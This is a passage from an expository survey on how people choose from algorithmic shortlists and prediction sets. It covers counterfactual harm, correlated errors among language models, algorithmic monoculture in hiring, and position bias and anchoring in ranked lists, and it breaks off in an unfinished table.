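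Confinement also guarantees failure whenever the right answer is missing. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Average accuracy hides such cases because others offset them. In the running example, with both at φ = 1, the numbers are:

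| Items shown | Right alone, wrong with the list | Wrong alone, right with the list | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 8.8% | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Showing two items therefore improves accuracy by 2.8 points, but it overturns a correct judgement in about one case in 17. Showing one item is no more accurate than showing all three, and it overturns a correct judgement in more than a fifth of cases. A doctor might reasonably object to showing only one or two items, especially if the patients who are harmed are not the ones who benefit.

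One can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. Suppose a person who is right alone would also be right with any list that contains the answer. Harm then occurs exactly when the person is right alone and the answer is off the list, so a record of unaided decisions is enough to estimate it. If shorter lists only help on average, some people may be wrong with a list that contains the answer they would have chosen alone, and the data give only a range. The lower end is the same as the earlier estimate, and the upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong alone and the answer was on the list. For lists of two items in the running example, the range is 6.0% to 36.5%, which is too wide to be reassuring.

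A designer can use these estimates to set a limit on harm and keep only the thresholds whose estimated harm stays within it. In data from two human studies, Straitouri and colleagues found that reducing harm also reduced accuracy. In the running example, a limit of 5% would rule out the two-item list, and with it the entire gain.

Confining people to a shortlist is most dangerous when the cases change and the list contains the right answer less often. On the second row of hard images in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ten-label list contained the right answer for only about 20% of images, so people confined to it could have been right no more often than that. People who were free to search beyond the list were right 30% of the time, but those who saw no list were right 52% of the time, so being free to search undid only part of the harm from a bad list. Zhang and colleagues suggest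 withholding predictions in such cases, if the system can detect them.

The evidence for restricting people to the shortlist comes mainly from laypeople sorting photographs, using shortlists that included the right answer about as often as intended. An experienced doctor who has examined the patient may be much better than they are at knowing when to choose something outside the list. For now, it seems reasonable to restrict people to the list where mistakes do little harm and new cases resemble the old ones, and to let them choose outside it elsewhere.

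### How people might read a set

A conformal set doesn't indicate which of its items is most likely, so people have to judge that themselves. Hullman and colleagues examine several ways to do this. Suppose a doctor first gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the algorithm then shows a set containing B and C, with 95% coverage.

- If she uses the set to check her own judgement, she may split the 95% between B and C in their original ratio of two to one. This gives B 63.3%, C 31.7% and A the remaining 5%.
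- If she treats the set as a hard limit and has no preference within it, she gives B and C 50% each and rules out A.
- If she is cautious, she chooses the action whose worst result, over B and C, is least bad.
- If she knows the system's record, she looks at how often each diagnosis turned out to be right when the algorithm showed exactly this set.

The last approach is the best for someone who has only the set to go on, but few people have seen enough cases to use it. The first wrongly applies average coverage to this particular set. If the algorithm tends to omit A when A is hard to spot, A's true probability could be well above 5%.

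The first two readings lead to different results even if the 95% is accurate here. If B is twice as likely as C, choosing B is right 63.3% of the time, while tossing a coin between them is right 47.5% of the time. Hullman and colleagues conclude that someone who just wants the best average result has no single best way to use a set. A reliable probability for each diagnosis would be easier to act on, although a doctor who knows something the algorithm doesn't would still have to adjust it. Trials that measure only accuracy can't show which reading people used, so a coverage level that works well for one group of users may not suit another.

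### When some mistakes cost more

The cautious rule considers only what is on the list. Kiyani and colleagues (2025) showed that this is the right approach for someone who wants the best guarantee on her loss while disregarding the worst α share of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider someone who cares about the average loss, including rare disasters. They prove that if the list has coverage 1 − α, the highest average loss an action can have is

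L(in) + α · max(0, L(out) − L(in)).

Here L(in) is the action's worst loss over answers on the list, and L(out) is its worst loss over answers off it. The best action minimizes this total.

Suppose a patient's list contains two mild conditions and has 95% coverage. Sending her home carries a loss of at most 2 if she has either of them, but 100 if she has a dangerous disease that is not on the list. Referring her to a specialist carries a loss of 5 whatever she has. Under the cautious rule, the doctor sends her home, because 2 is less than 5. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.9 for sending her home and 5 for the referral, so the doctor should refer her. Sending her home is better only if the list misses the right answer less than about 3% of the time.

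The proof assumes that coverage holds for each patient, which conformal prediction can't guarantee. Wang and Dobriban still apply the rule with ordinary average coverage. It reduced critical mistakes in their tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks. They also design the lists to keep this worst-case loss low, rather than to be as short as possible.

The outcome may also depend on the action, as when a doctor chooses between two drugs. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers a separate set of likely outcomes for each action, and studies what guarantee would justify choosing the action with the best worst case. Ordinary coverage for each drug isn't enough, because a set that wrongly leaves out a bad outcome makes its drug look safer, and the doctor is then more likely to choose it. If each of the two drugs' sets has 90% coverage, the set for the chosen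 drug could still miss the true outcome up to 20% of the time.

None of this helps much with top-item recovery, where every mistake is equally bad. If the list has two or more items, any choice could be wrong, so every option has a worst-case loss of 1 and the formula can't rank them. The person has to choose using her own knowledge of the case.

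## Does it help if the algorithm and the person make different mistakes?

Different mistakes help if the algorithm and the person disagree about the inferior items, but they hurt if the algorithm underrates x1. In the running example, when the algorithm tends to rank x3 above x2, the person and the algorithm together have a 74.0% chance of finding x1, up from 69.3%, even though that algorithm is no more accurate on its own.

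### Random errors and different central orders

In the example so far, the person and the algorithm share a central order, and their mistakes differ only by chance. Averaging many of their rankings would remove these mistakes.

Averaging an algorithm's rankings cannot remove a difference between its central order and the person's. If the algorithm's central order is x1, x3, x2, it ranks x3 ahead of x2 more often than not, and averaging a thousand of its rankings would only make that clearer. Its order may differ because it learned from people with other tastes, or because it lacks a fact about x3 that the person knows.

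An algorithm that makes different mistakes from the person can be useful. In an example from Song and colleagues, a driver choosing among three routes picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it. If a map application always offers her only the best and worst routes, she is right every time, because she never confuses those two. If it offered her the best two, she would still be right only 90% of the time.

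### The swap argument

To generalise this, Song and colleagues compare two algorithms that are identical except that two items, xi and xj, are swapped in the central order. The aligned algorithm puts xi ahead of xj, as the person's own order does, and the misaligned one puts xj ahead.

1. A shortlist that contains both items, or neither, is equally likely from the two algorithms.
2. The remaining shortlists form pairs that differ only in whether they include xi or xj. The aligned algorithm shows the version with xi more often. The misaligned algorithm has the same two probabilities the other way round.
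3. The person is more likely to choose any other item on the list if its rival is xj, since xj is easier for her to reject.

Changing to the misaligned algorithm therefore makes her less likely to end up with xi and more likely to end up with each of the other items. This raises her chance of getting x1 if xi and xj are both inferior, and lowers it if xi is x1. The argument works for both the Mallows and the Plackett–Luce models.

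In the running example, the swap exchanges the probabilities of two shortlists:

| Shortlist | Person picks x1 from it | Shown if the central order is x1, x2, x3 | Shown if it is x1, x3, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 73.1% | 66.5% | 24.5% |
| x1 and x3 | 84.4% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| x2 and x3 | 0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| **Pair finds x1** | | **69.3%** | **74.0%** |

The best item is on the list 91.0% of the time in both cases, so the whole gain comes from the person's choice. She chooses better because x1 now usually appears alongside x3, which she rejects more reliably than x2.

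Repeating such swaps leads to the best and worst possible algorithms for top-item recovery. The best central order is x1, xn, …, x2, with the best item first and the rest in reverse. The worst is x2, …, xn, x1. For three items at φ = 1, the six possible central orders give these results:

| Algorithm's central order | Algorithm alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x3, x2 | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| x1, x2, x3 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
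| x3, x1, x2 | 24.5% | 62.7% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 24.5% | 56.2% |
| x3, x2, x1 | 9.0% | 27.2% |
| x2, x3, x1 | 9.0% | 25.5% |

The person alone finds x1 66.5% of the time, so only the two algorithms with x1 first in their central order help her. The algorithm in the third row comes surprisingly close, even though it puts x1 first only a quarter of the time, because it usually keeps x1 on the list and drops x2, the item she is most likely to choose by mistake.

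A designer can't get the same gain by rearranging an ordinary algorithm's output. Suppose the algorithm has the true central order and shows its first and last items instead of its first two. The pair then finds x1 only 61.0% of the time, because the algorithm often ranks x1 in the middle and so doesn't show it. To get that gain, the algorithm has to rank x1 as reliably as before and differ only in how it orders the other items, which probably requires different data or a different method.

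### When the second-best item is worth something

The misaligned algorithm also changes what happens when the person misses x1. With the aligned algorithm, she ends up with x2 24.5% of the time and x3 6.2% of the time. With the misaligned one, she ends up with x2 13.2% of the time and x3 12.8% of the time. Both outcomes count equally as misses in top-item recovery, but a traveller would rather have the second-best hotel than the worst.

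Suppose x3 is worth nothing and x2 is worth some fraction of x1. For three items with two shown, misalignment raises the average value of the person's choice only if that fraction is below

(1 − q) / (1 + q + q²),

where q = exp(−φ) and φ is the person's accuracy. The algorithm's accuracy affects the size of the gain or loss but not the threshold. At φ = 1 the threshold is 42%. For a more accurate person, with φ = 2, it is 75%, and for a very noisy one, with φ = 0.2, it is only 7%. A noisy person is nearly as likely to pick x3 as x1 when she sees them together, so it is safer to show her two good items.

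Song and colleagues find the same pattern for longer lists. Swapping two items hurts if both are nearly as good as x1, or if the person is very noisy and the items have different values. Swapping them helps if x1 is far more valuable than both, the person is reasonably accurate and the two items are far apart in her order. In their simulation with four items, the aligned algorithm was best when values fell gradually from one item to the next, and the reversed order x1, x4, x3, x2 became best only when x1 was worth much more than the others.

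Under the Plackett–Luce model, they prove that a swap is harmful if both items are within 1.27β of the best. This fits Donahue and Raghavan's finding that, with two options, the inferior one does more harm as it gets worse, until it is about 1.28β below the best.

Song and colleagues suggest that designers could worry less about matching an algorithm to each user when users don't know their own tastes well. That advice seems too broad. The threshold falls as the user becomes noisier, so an unsure user gains from a misaligned algorithm only if the runners-up are worth very little to her. This may be true of a diagnosis, but it is rarely true of films, because the second-best film is usually enjoyable too.

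### Two different wrong favourites

The person and the algorithm can also both be wrong about x1. Suppose the algorithm's central order is x2, x1, x3 and the person's is x3, x1, x2, with φ = 1 for both. Each finds x1 only 24.5% of the time alone, but together they find it 51.1% of the time. The algorithm usually removes x3, which the person tends to rank first, and the person then usually chooses x1 over x2. If both central orders were x2, x1, x3, the pair would find x1 24.5% of the time, the same as either alone.

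Shahkar and colleagues give a general condition for such gains. The two rankers must be equally noisy, their central orders must put the same number of wrong items ahead of x1, and no item may be ahead of x1 in both. The pair then does better than either ranker alone or paired with a copy of itself. Their proof of complementarity covers any number of wrong items under the Plackett–Luce model, but under the Mallows model it covers only a shortlist of two with one wrong item ahead of x1 in each order.

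The condition of equal numbers matters. If the algorithm's central order is correct and the person's has x2 first, the pair finds x1 in 35.8% of cases. That is better than the person alone (24.5%) but far worse than the algorithm alone (66.5%).

Shahkar and colleagues looked for these effects in their test of six open-weight language models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They took questions that two models were almost equally likely to get right and grouped these questions by which answer each model ranked first. As the theory predicts, pairs tended to gain if both models ranked the right answer first or if they ranked different wrong answers first, and tended to lose if both ranked the same wrong answer first.

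They also paired each model with itself. For each model and subject, they measured the share of questions where the right answer was the model's first or second choice, and the share where self-pairing raised the chance of being right. The correlation between the two shares was 0.89, but part of this correlation is expected because both are calculated from the same probabilities. We can also infer little from it about the size of the benefit, because the change in accuracy was less closely related to the share of improved questions.

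A real pair of models meets the theory's conditions on only some questions, which helps explain why most mixed pairs did not beat their better member overall. The models often differ in accuracy, and on many questions both rank the same wrong answer first.

### How often AI models share their mistakes

Several larger studies have measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong option, and so were accurate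 models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

Some of this overlap may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong. The cause hardly matters for a shortlist, because a wrong option that misleads both rankers does the same harm whatever the reason.

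*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Purely random errors would have been spread across the wrong options, so this looks much more like a shared central order than like noise. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

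One can express the overlap as a number of independent opinions. If k judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, a standard formula makes them equivalent to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

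A whole group of models can fail together more often than correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models available in mid-2026 on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. No vote or shortlist built from these models' answers could have been right on those problems. Chen also gave models 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got each question right when they were multiple choice, but every model failed on ten of them when the options were removed. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together on tasks such as diagnosis, where nobody supplies the options.

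Chen's results also show that diversity is not enough, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 trios from 15 models, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard set of questions, and two points less accurate on an easier set. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, groups of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. This agrees with Shahkar and colleagues' finding that pairs work best if their members are similarly accurate.

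Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two models judge whether claims are true, and their error rates on false claims are p1 and p2, both accept the same false claim with probability

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

Suppose the algorithm and the person are each wrong 20% of the time. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the chance that both are wrong falls from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to about 17%, with ρ still at 0.36, would reduce it by the same amount.

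The drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who paired models from different families instead of the same family. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to extract true-or-false answers from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell there too. Someone choosing a second model to check the first should therefore consider how accurate it is before considering who made it.

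A model may benefit more from being paired with a person than with a second model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions, and surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. It also doesn't show how closely people's errors match those of models. In the diagnostic study, groups that mixed physicians and models beat groups of only physicians or only models, which suggests that the two make different mistakes in medicine. In the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, however, people tended to struggle with the same examples as the model. Seeing the algorithm's ranking before forming her own may also make a person's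 mistakes more like the algorithm's.

### One algorithm for people with different tastes

A recommender usually serves many people, and an order that helps one of them can hurt another. Song and colleagues consider a population with several types of people, each with its own true order. They compare uplift, which requires every type to benefit, with total welfare, the average value of people's choices weighted by how common each type is.

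The two aims can conflict even with three items. Suppose the true order is x1, x2, x3 for 90% of users and x2, x3, x1 for the other 10%. Everyone has φ = 1 and cares only about finding their own favourite. The algorithm shows two items.

| What the algorithm shows | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three items | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Always x1 and x3 | 84.4% | 0% | 76.0% |
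| Usually x1 and x3, with a little noise | 83.7% | 4.2% | 75.7% |
| Always x1 and x2 | 73.1% | 84.4% | 74.2% |

Showing x1 and x3 gives the highest average, because x3 is easy for the majority to reject. But x3 doesn't help the minority, who can no longer find their favourite. Showing x1 and x2 helps both groups and lowers the average by less than two points. The third row uses an algorithm with the central order x1, x3, x2 and φ = 3, which occasionally shows x2. As a result, each majority user loses 0.7 points and each minority user gains 4.2.

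Song and colleagues explain why a little noise has such lopsided effects. When an unusual item appears, the people who want it have a good chance of choosing it, and most of the others correctly ignore it. However, noise can never raise total welfare above that of the best fixed list, because a noisy algorithm's welfare is an average over the lists it might show, and one of those lists must be at least as good as the average.

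A noisy algorithm can still achieve uplift where no fixed list does. Suppose there are ten items and three groups of users, each with a different favourite. The users are very noisy (φ = 0.2), and when choosing alone they pick their favourite only 21% of the time. If the algorithm always shows the same two items, at least one group never sees its favourite. If it instead shows two of the three favourites at random each time, each group sees its favourite two-thirds of the time and picks it more than half the time when it is shown, so every user's chance of picking their favourite rises to at least 37%.

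Finding the list with the highest total welfare is computationally hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items out of a hundred. One can't simply score each item and take the best ten, because one group's favourite item distracts another group, and how much depends on what else is on the list. Song and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even in top-item recovery. A method that solved every case quickly would therefore also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Deciding whether any algorithm can achieve uplift is NP-hard too.

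These results apply to the worst case, and ordinary cases are much easier. Song and colleagues wrote the welfare problem in a form that standard optimisation software can solve. The software found the best list in under three minutes in every test, including one with 20 items and 720 types of user.

In top-item recovery, if the list is long enough, the algorithm can also achieve uplift by always showing every item that is somebody's favourite and leaving out the rest. As long as this leaves out at least one item, everyone still sees their favourite and has fewer other items to choose by mistake. Among fixed lists that achieve uplift, this one also has the highest total welfare. But if people's tastes vary, the list may need to include hundreds of favourites.

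In one of the paper's simulations, requiring uplift lowered the best possible welfare from 0.989 to 0.954 at most, which seems a small loss. Another simulation used the real preferences of about 5,000 people who had ranked different kinds of sushi. It included five kinds, of which a menu could show three, and valued them from 4 down to 0 according to each person's ranking. It then added noise to people's choices and compared three menus: the one with the highest total welfare, the one that helped the most people, and the top three from the most common ranking.

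At most levels of noise, the menu with the highest total welfare helped far fewer people than the other two. The menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both measures. Once people were accurate enough, every menu helped a smaller share of them, because someone who reliably knows what she likes gains little from a shorter menu and may lose her favourite. The data do not separate real differences in taste from careless reporting. Song and colleagues assumed that all the variety in the rankings was real, which probably overstates how much tastes vary and makes a single menu look worse.

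### When competitors use the same ranking

People who share an algorithm may also compete for the same items. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each want to hire one candidate. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither used it.

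With three candidates, of whom only x1 has any value, this happens if the evaluators have φ = 1 and the algorithm has φ = 1.1.

| Firm's own choice | Other firm uses an evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 46.9% | 45.8% |
| Algorithm | 48.6% | 46.2% |

The table gives the firm's chance of hiring x1. The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each has a 46.2% chance instead of 46.9%. If the shared ranking puts x1 last, neither firm hires her, whereas with separate evaluators the second firm might still hire her.

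The loss in this example is small. More generally, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, as long as the rankings are more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

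Firms can also reduce the loss while still sharing a ranking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) shows that if the shared ranking averages many independent estimates, the chance that the firms hire only the best candidates approaches one as the number of estimates grows. The loss in the original model comes from relying on one noisy ranking, and averaging recovers information that a single ranking misses. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that firms sharing a ranking can do much better if they account for other firms using it too, instead of all interviewing the same top candidates.

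Using different language models is a weaker remedy, because their rankings are so alike. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. In a related simulation in which each firm hired one person, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

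## What happens when the order of the list sways the person?

If the order of the list sways the person strongly enough, showing her a shortlist is worse than letting the algorithm choose. In the running example, a person who takes the algorithm's order as the truth finds x1 55.2% of the time. The algorithm alone finds it 66.5% of the time, and a pair with independent judgements 69.3%.

### A person pulled towards the algorithm's order

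In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue and colleagues add this influence, called anchoring, to the Mallows model. The algorithm draws its ranking first. The person then draws hers, and a weight w between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the algorithm's ranking pulls her. The probability of each ranking she might draw is proportional to

exp(−φ · [(1 − w)·d(true) + w·d(algorithm)]).

Here d(true) is the number of pairs her ranking puts in the opposite order from the true ranking, and d(algorithm) is the same count against the algorithm's ranking. She judges independently when w = 0, while at w = 1 she ignores her own knowledge and treats the algorithm's ranking as the true order.

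Suppose φ = 1 and the algorithm draws x2, x1, x3, so it shows x2 and x1. An independent person picks x1 from these two 73.1% of the time. A person with w = 0.5 is equally likely to pick either, and a person with w = 1 picks x1 26.9% of the time.

A fully anchored person picks the algorithm's first item 73.1% of the time and its second item 26.9% of the time, whichever items they are. The best item, x1, is in first place 66.5% of the time and in second place 24.5% of the time, so

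P(the pair finds x1) = 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 0.552.

Donahue and colleagues prove that full anchoring (w = 1) makes the pair worse than the algorithm alone for any shortlist of two or more items, however accurate the person and the algorithm are. A fully anchored person's chance of picking an item depends only on its place in the list, so the pair's success rate is a weighted average of the chances that x1 is in first place, in second place and so on. The algorithm is most likely to put x1 first, so every pick from a lower place brings the average down. Unlike an independent person, who often has a good reason to pass over the first item, a fully anchored person does so at random and adds no information about which item is best.

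The paper's proof reuses the swap that matched good events with bad ones in the independent case. There, the swap made the algorithm's ranking more likely but the person's less likely. Now her ranking is centred on the algorithm's, so the swap only relabels the items and doesn't change how likely her ranking is. Every bad event is therefore more likely than the good event it matches.

With partial anchoring, the three-item example gives these chances of finding x1:

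| Weight w | One item shown | Two items shown | Three items shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| 0.25 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 0.75 | 66.5% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

The gain from a two-item shortlist is gone once w reaches about 0.22. Beyond that, the algorithm should show one item.

Donahue and colleagues simulated this with five items and an equally accurate person and algorithm. Complementarity occurred only when the anchoring was fairly weak, the list was short, or both. They found a similar pattern with Gaussian errors, where anchoring shifts an item's expected value towards that of the item that truly belongs in the position the algorithm gave it. They advise showing fewer items to people who anchor, possibly only one.

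This model of anchoring is pessimistic because anchoring can pull the person into the algorithm's mistakes but never makes her more accurate when the algorithm is right. An entirely correct ranking matches the true order, so w makes no difference to her choice. If she instead sometimes took the first item without thinking and otherwise judged the two items independently, her success rate would be between 66.5% and 69.3%, and never lower than the algorithm's. The harm therefore depends on whether the order changes how people judge the items or only how many they consider.

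### Experiments with reordered lists

Researchers can test for anchoring by changing the order of a list without telling its users. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Because the first result may simply have been better most of the time, the researchers ran a second round in which they swapped the first two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Separate judges compared the results for relevance.

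The table combines the normal and swapped pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the first two results.

| | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred the first | 34 | 2 |
| Judges preferred the second | 15 | 9 |

Relevance clearly mattered, but the first result got most of the clicks even when the second was better. The students had looked at both results about equally often in the first round, so position seems to have affected their judgement. However, only five or six students in each group had usable eye-tracking data. The judges also disagreed in about one in six comparisons, so some of the 15 "wrong" clicks may have been reasonable.

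Students who saw the reversed page partly compensated by looking at more results and clicking further down, at an average position of 4.0 instead of 2.7. But they also clicked less often and chose less relevant results. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, likewise found that students looked harder when the ranking was worse but still strongly favoured the higher results.

About ten years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when it was moved to second place and 50% when it was moved to the bottom of the page. Relevance influenced what the students clicked more than position did, although position had more influence on where they looked. The students rated relevance themselves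 after choosing, so they may have rated some results highly because they had already clicked them. Most of them studied library science or a related subject, which probably made them better than average at searching.

The order of results has a larger effect on finding the answer when the answer is far down the page. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people searched longer in these cases and were less likely to find the answer, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website.

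Other studies suggest that position affects clicks more than it affects opinions. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), the odds of a click on an accurate result fell by about 16% with each step down the list, but people rated accurate results as equally trustworthy wherever they appeared. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) reports that higher positions received more clicks even when the recommendations were in random order. People could still recognise a good recommendation, though, since the most relevant item raised the click rate of whatever position it was in by 29% on average.

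### Hotels in random order

The largest of these experiments took place on the travel site Expedia. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches, about a third of which showed hotels in random order. On the random lists, a hotel in one of the first five places was about six percentage points more likely to get a click than one below twentieth place, after adjusting for price, stars and other features. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made practically no difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks on the random lists led to a booking.

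On Expedia's normal lists, clicks on higher-ranked hotels led to bookings more often because Expedia had put better hotels there. Anyone who studied only those lists might wrongly conclude that a high position persuades people to book.

The random lists suggest that people judge a hotel on its merits once they have opened its page. But people who click on the thirtieth hotel may be keener to book than people who click on the first, which could hide a real drop in how attractive the lower hotels seem. The data also include only searches with at least one click and contain a disproportionate number of bookings, so they are a poor guide to how often people click or book overall, though comparisons between positions are safer.

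### Trust in the order and the cost of looking further

People might prefer the top of a list because they expect the best items to be there, or because looking further takes effort. Both explanations predict the same clicks until the order changes. If the ranking gets worse, people can learn to distrust it and stop expecting the best items at the top, but scrolling still takes the same effort.

Ursu argues that the position effect on Expedia comes from effort. Expedia often placed an advertisement for an unnamed discount hotel in fifth place, which pushed the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth. People then clicked on that hotel less, even though its rank among the hotels was the same. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average cost of a one-place drop at $1.92, compared with $2.64 in the earlier dissertation. The argument assumes that people leave out the advertisement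 when they judge a hotel's rank. Someone who believes that the best hotels are near the top of the page would also click less on a hotel that was pushed down.

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, point out that shoppers who don't know a list is random may still trust its order. Secretly shuffling the list therefore can't show whether they favor the top items because they trust the order or because looking further down takes effort. To separate the two, the researchers told some people that the order was random.

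In their first experiment, 961 participants each chose ten times from a list of ten imaginary products. Every product had a visible bonus, worth 20 points on average, and a hidden one, worth 40. Participants lost one point each time they clicked on a product to see its hidden bonus. Two groups saw the products in random order, but only one was told so. The third group's lists were roughly ordered by hidden bonus, from highest to lowest, but this group wasn't told either.

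Even people who knew the order was random clicked more on the products near the top. For them, moving a product down one place reduced clicks as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. In the group with the informative order, the effect equalled 0.55 points. This difference was absent in the first round, so people must have learned to trust the order. The researchers estimated that trust accounted for 65% of the gap in clicks between first and tenth place in the informative-order group, and effort for 35%.

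Trusting the order was also sensible, because that group earned 68.4 points per round, slightly more than the 67.2 earned by people who knew their list was random. The difference was larger in a second experiment with 3,533 participants and lists of 20 products, at 70.0 points compared with 67.2.

People can keep trusting a ranking after it stops being informative. In the second experiment, the researchers started some people with the informative order, then switched them to a random one without telling them. These people kept favouring the top for several rounds. For others, the researchers moved the two worst products to the top, as a shop might do with items it wanted to sell. A model that attributed the whole position effect to effort predicted that this would reduce shoppers' surplus by 3.3%, while a model that let shoppers learn predicted a reduction of only 0.84%.

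The effort and trust parts of the effect have different consequences in the anchoring model. Someone who stops reading after a few items has in effect received a shorter list, and she can still judge those items independently. This can even help her, since a list of two was best in the earlier five-item example. If she stops after the first item, she does exactly as well as the algorithm alone. Neither way of stopping early causes the losses the model predicts for full anchoring.

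The search-engine studies come closer to that model, since students looked at both results and still preferred the first. They could judge only from a title and a few lines of text, whereas Expedia's users could open a hotel's page and see pictures and reviews. People probably rely more on the order when they can't easily examine the items. None of these experiments estimates w, so we can't say how often real users have a w above 0.22, the point at which a two-item shortlist stops helping.

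### Suggestions from an AI chat

Chat systems may change how far people look because writing a request takes effort too. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some could win tickets to the event they chose. One group used ordinary menus and a search box, another used an AI chat, and a third had both.

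| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Average search time, in minutes | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

People using the chat spent 37% of their time writing requests and waiting for answers, compared with 3% for people using menus. Those who spent more of their time this way were more likely to choose one of the first ten events. Allu and Kagan call this prompting fatigue, meaning that people have less patience for reading the list by the time it appears. The results were similar for all three language models, which is unsurprising because the models only worded the replies and a separate system chose the events.

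The menus listed events by date, while the chat put the closest matches to the request first, which complicates the comparison. Someone who has asked for a particular band is right to take one of the first results.

The order was much less useful for vague requests such as "something fun this weekend". Among people who never named a particular event, artist or team, those who chose from beyond the first ten valued their event $6.70 more. That difference doesn't prove that looking further would have helped the others. Some may have stopped early because nothing further down the list was any better. The chat group valued their events significantly less than the group that had both tools, but the gap between chat and menus could easily be due to chance.

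Findings about one kind of list may not apply to another. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) reports that standard assumptions from web search fail for carousels, the rows of items that streaming services use. Findings about either format may not apply to a chat reply that names three options in a paragraph.

### Shuffling the list, hiding ranks and judging first

A designer who worries about anchoring could shuffle the shortlist, so that its order no longer reflects the algorithm's ranking. In the three-item example, the result depends heavily on how the person uses the list:

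| What the algorithm shows | She judges independently | She takes the displayed order as the truth | She takes the first item |
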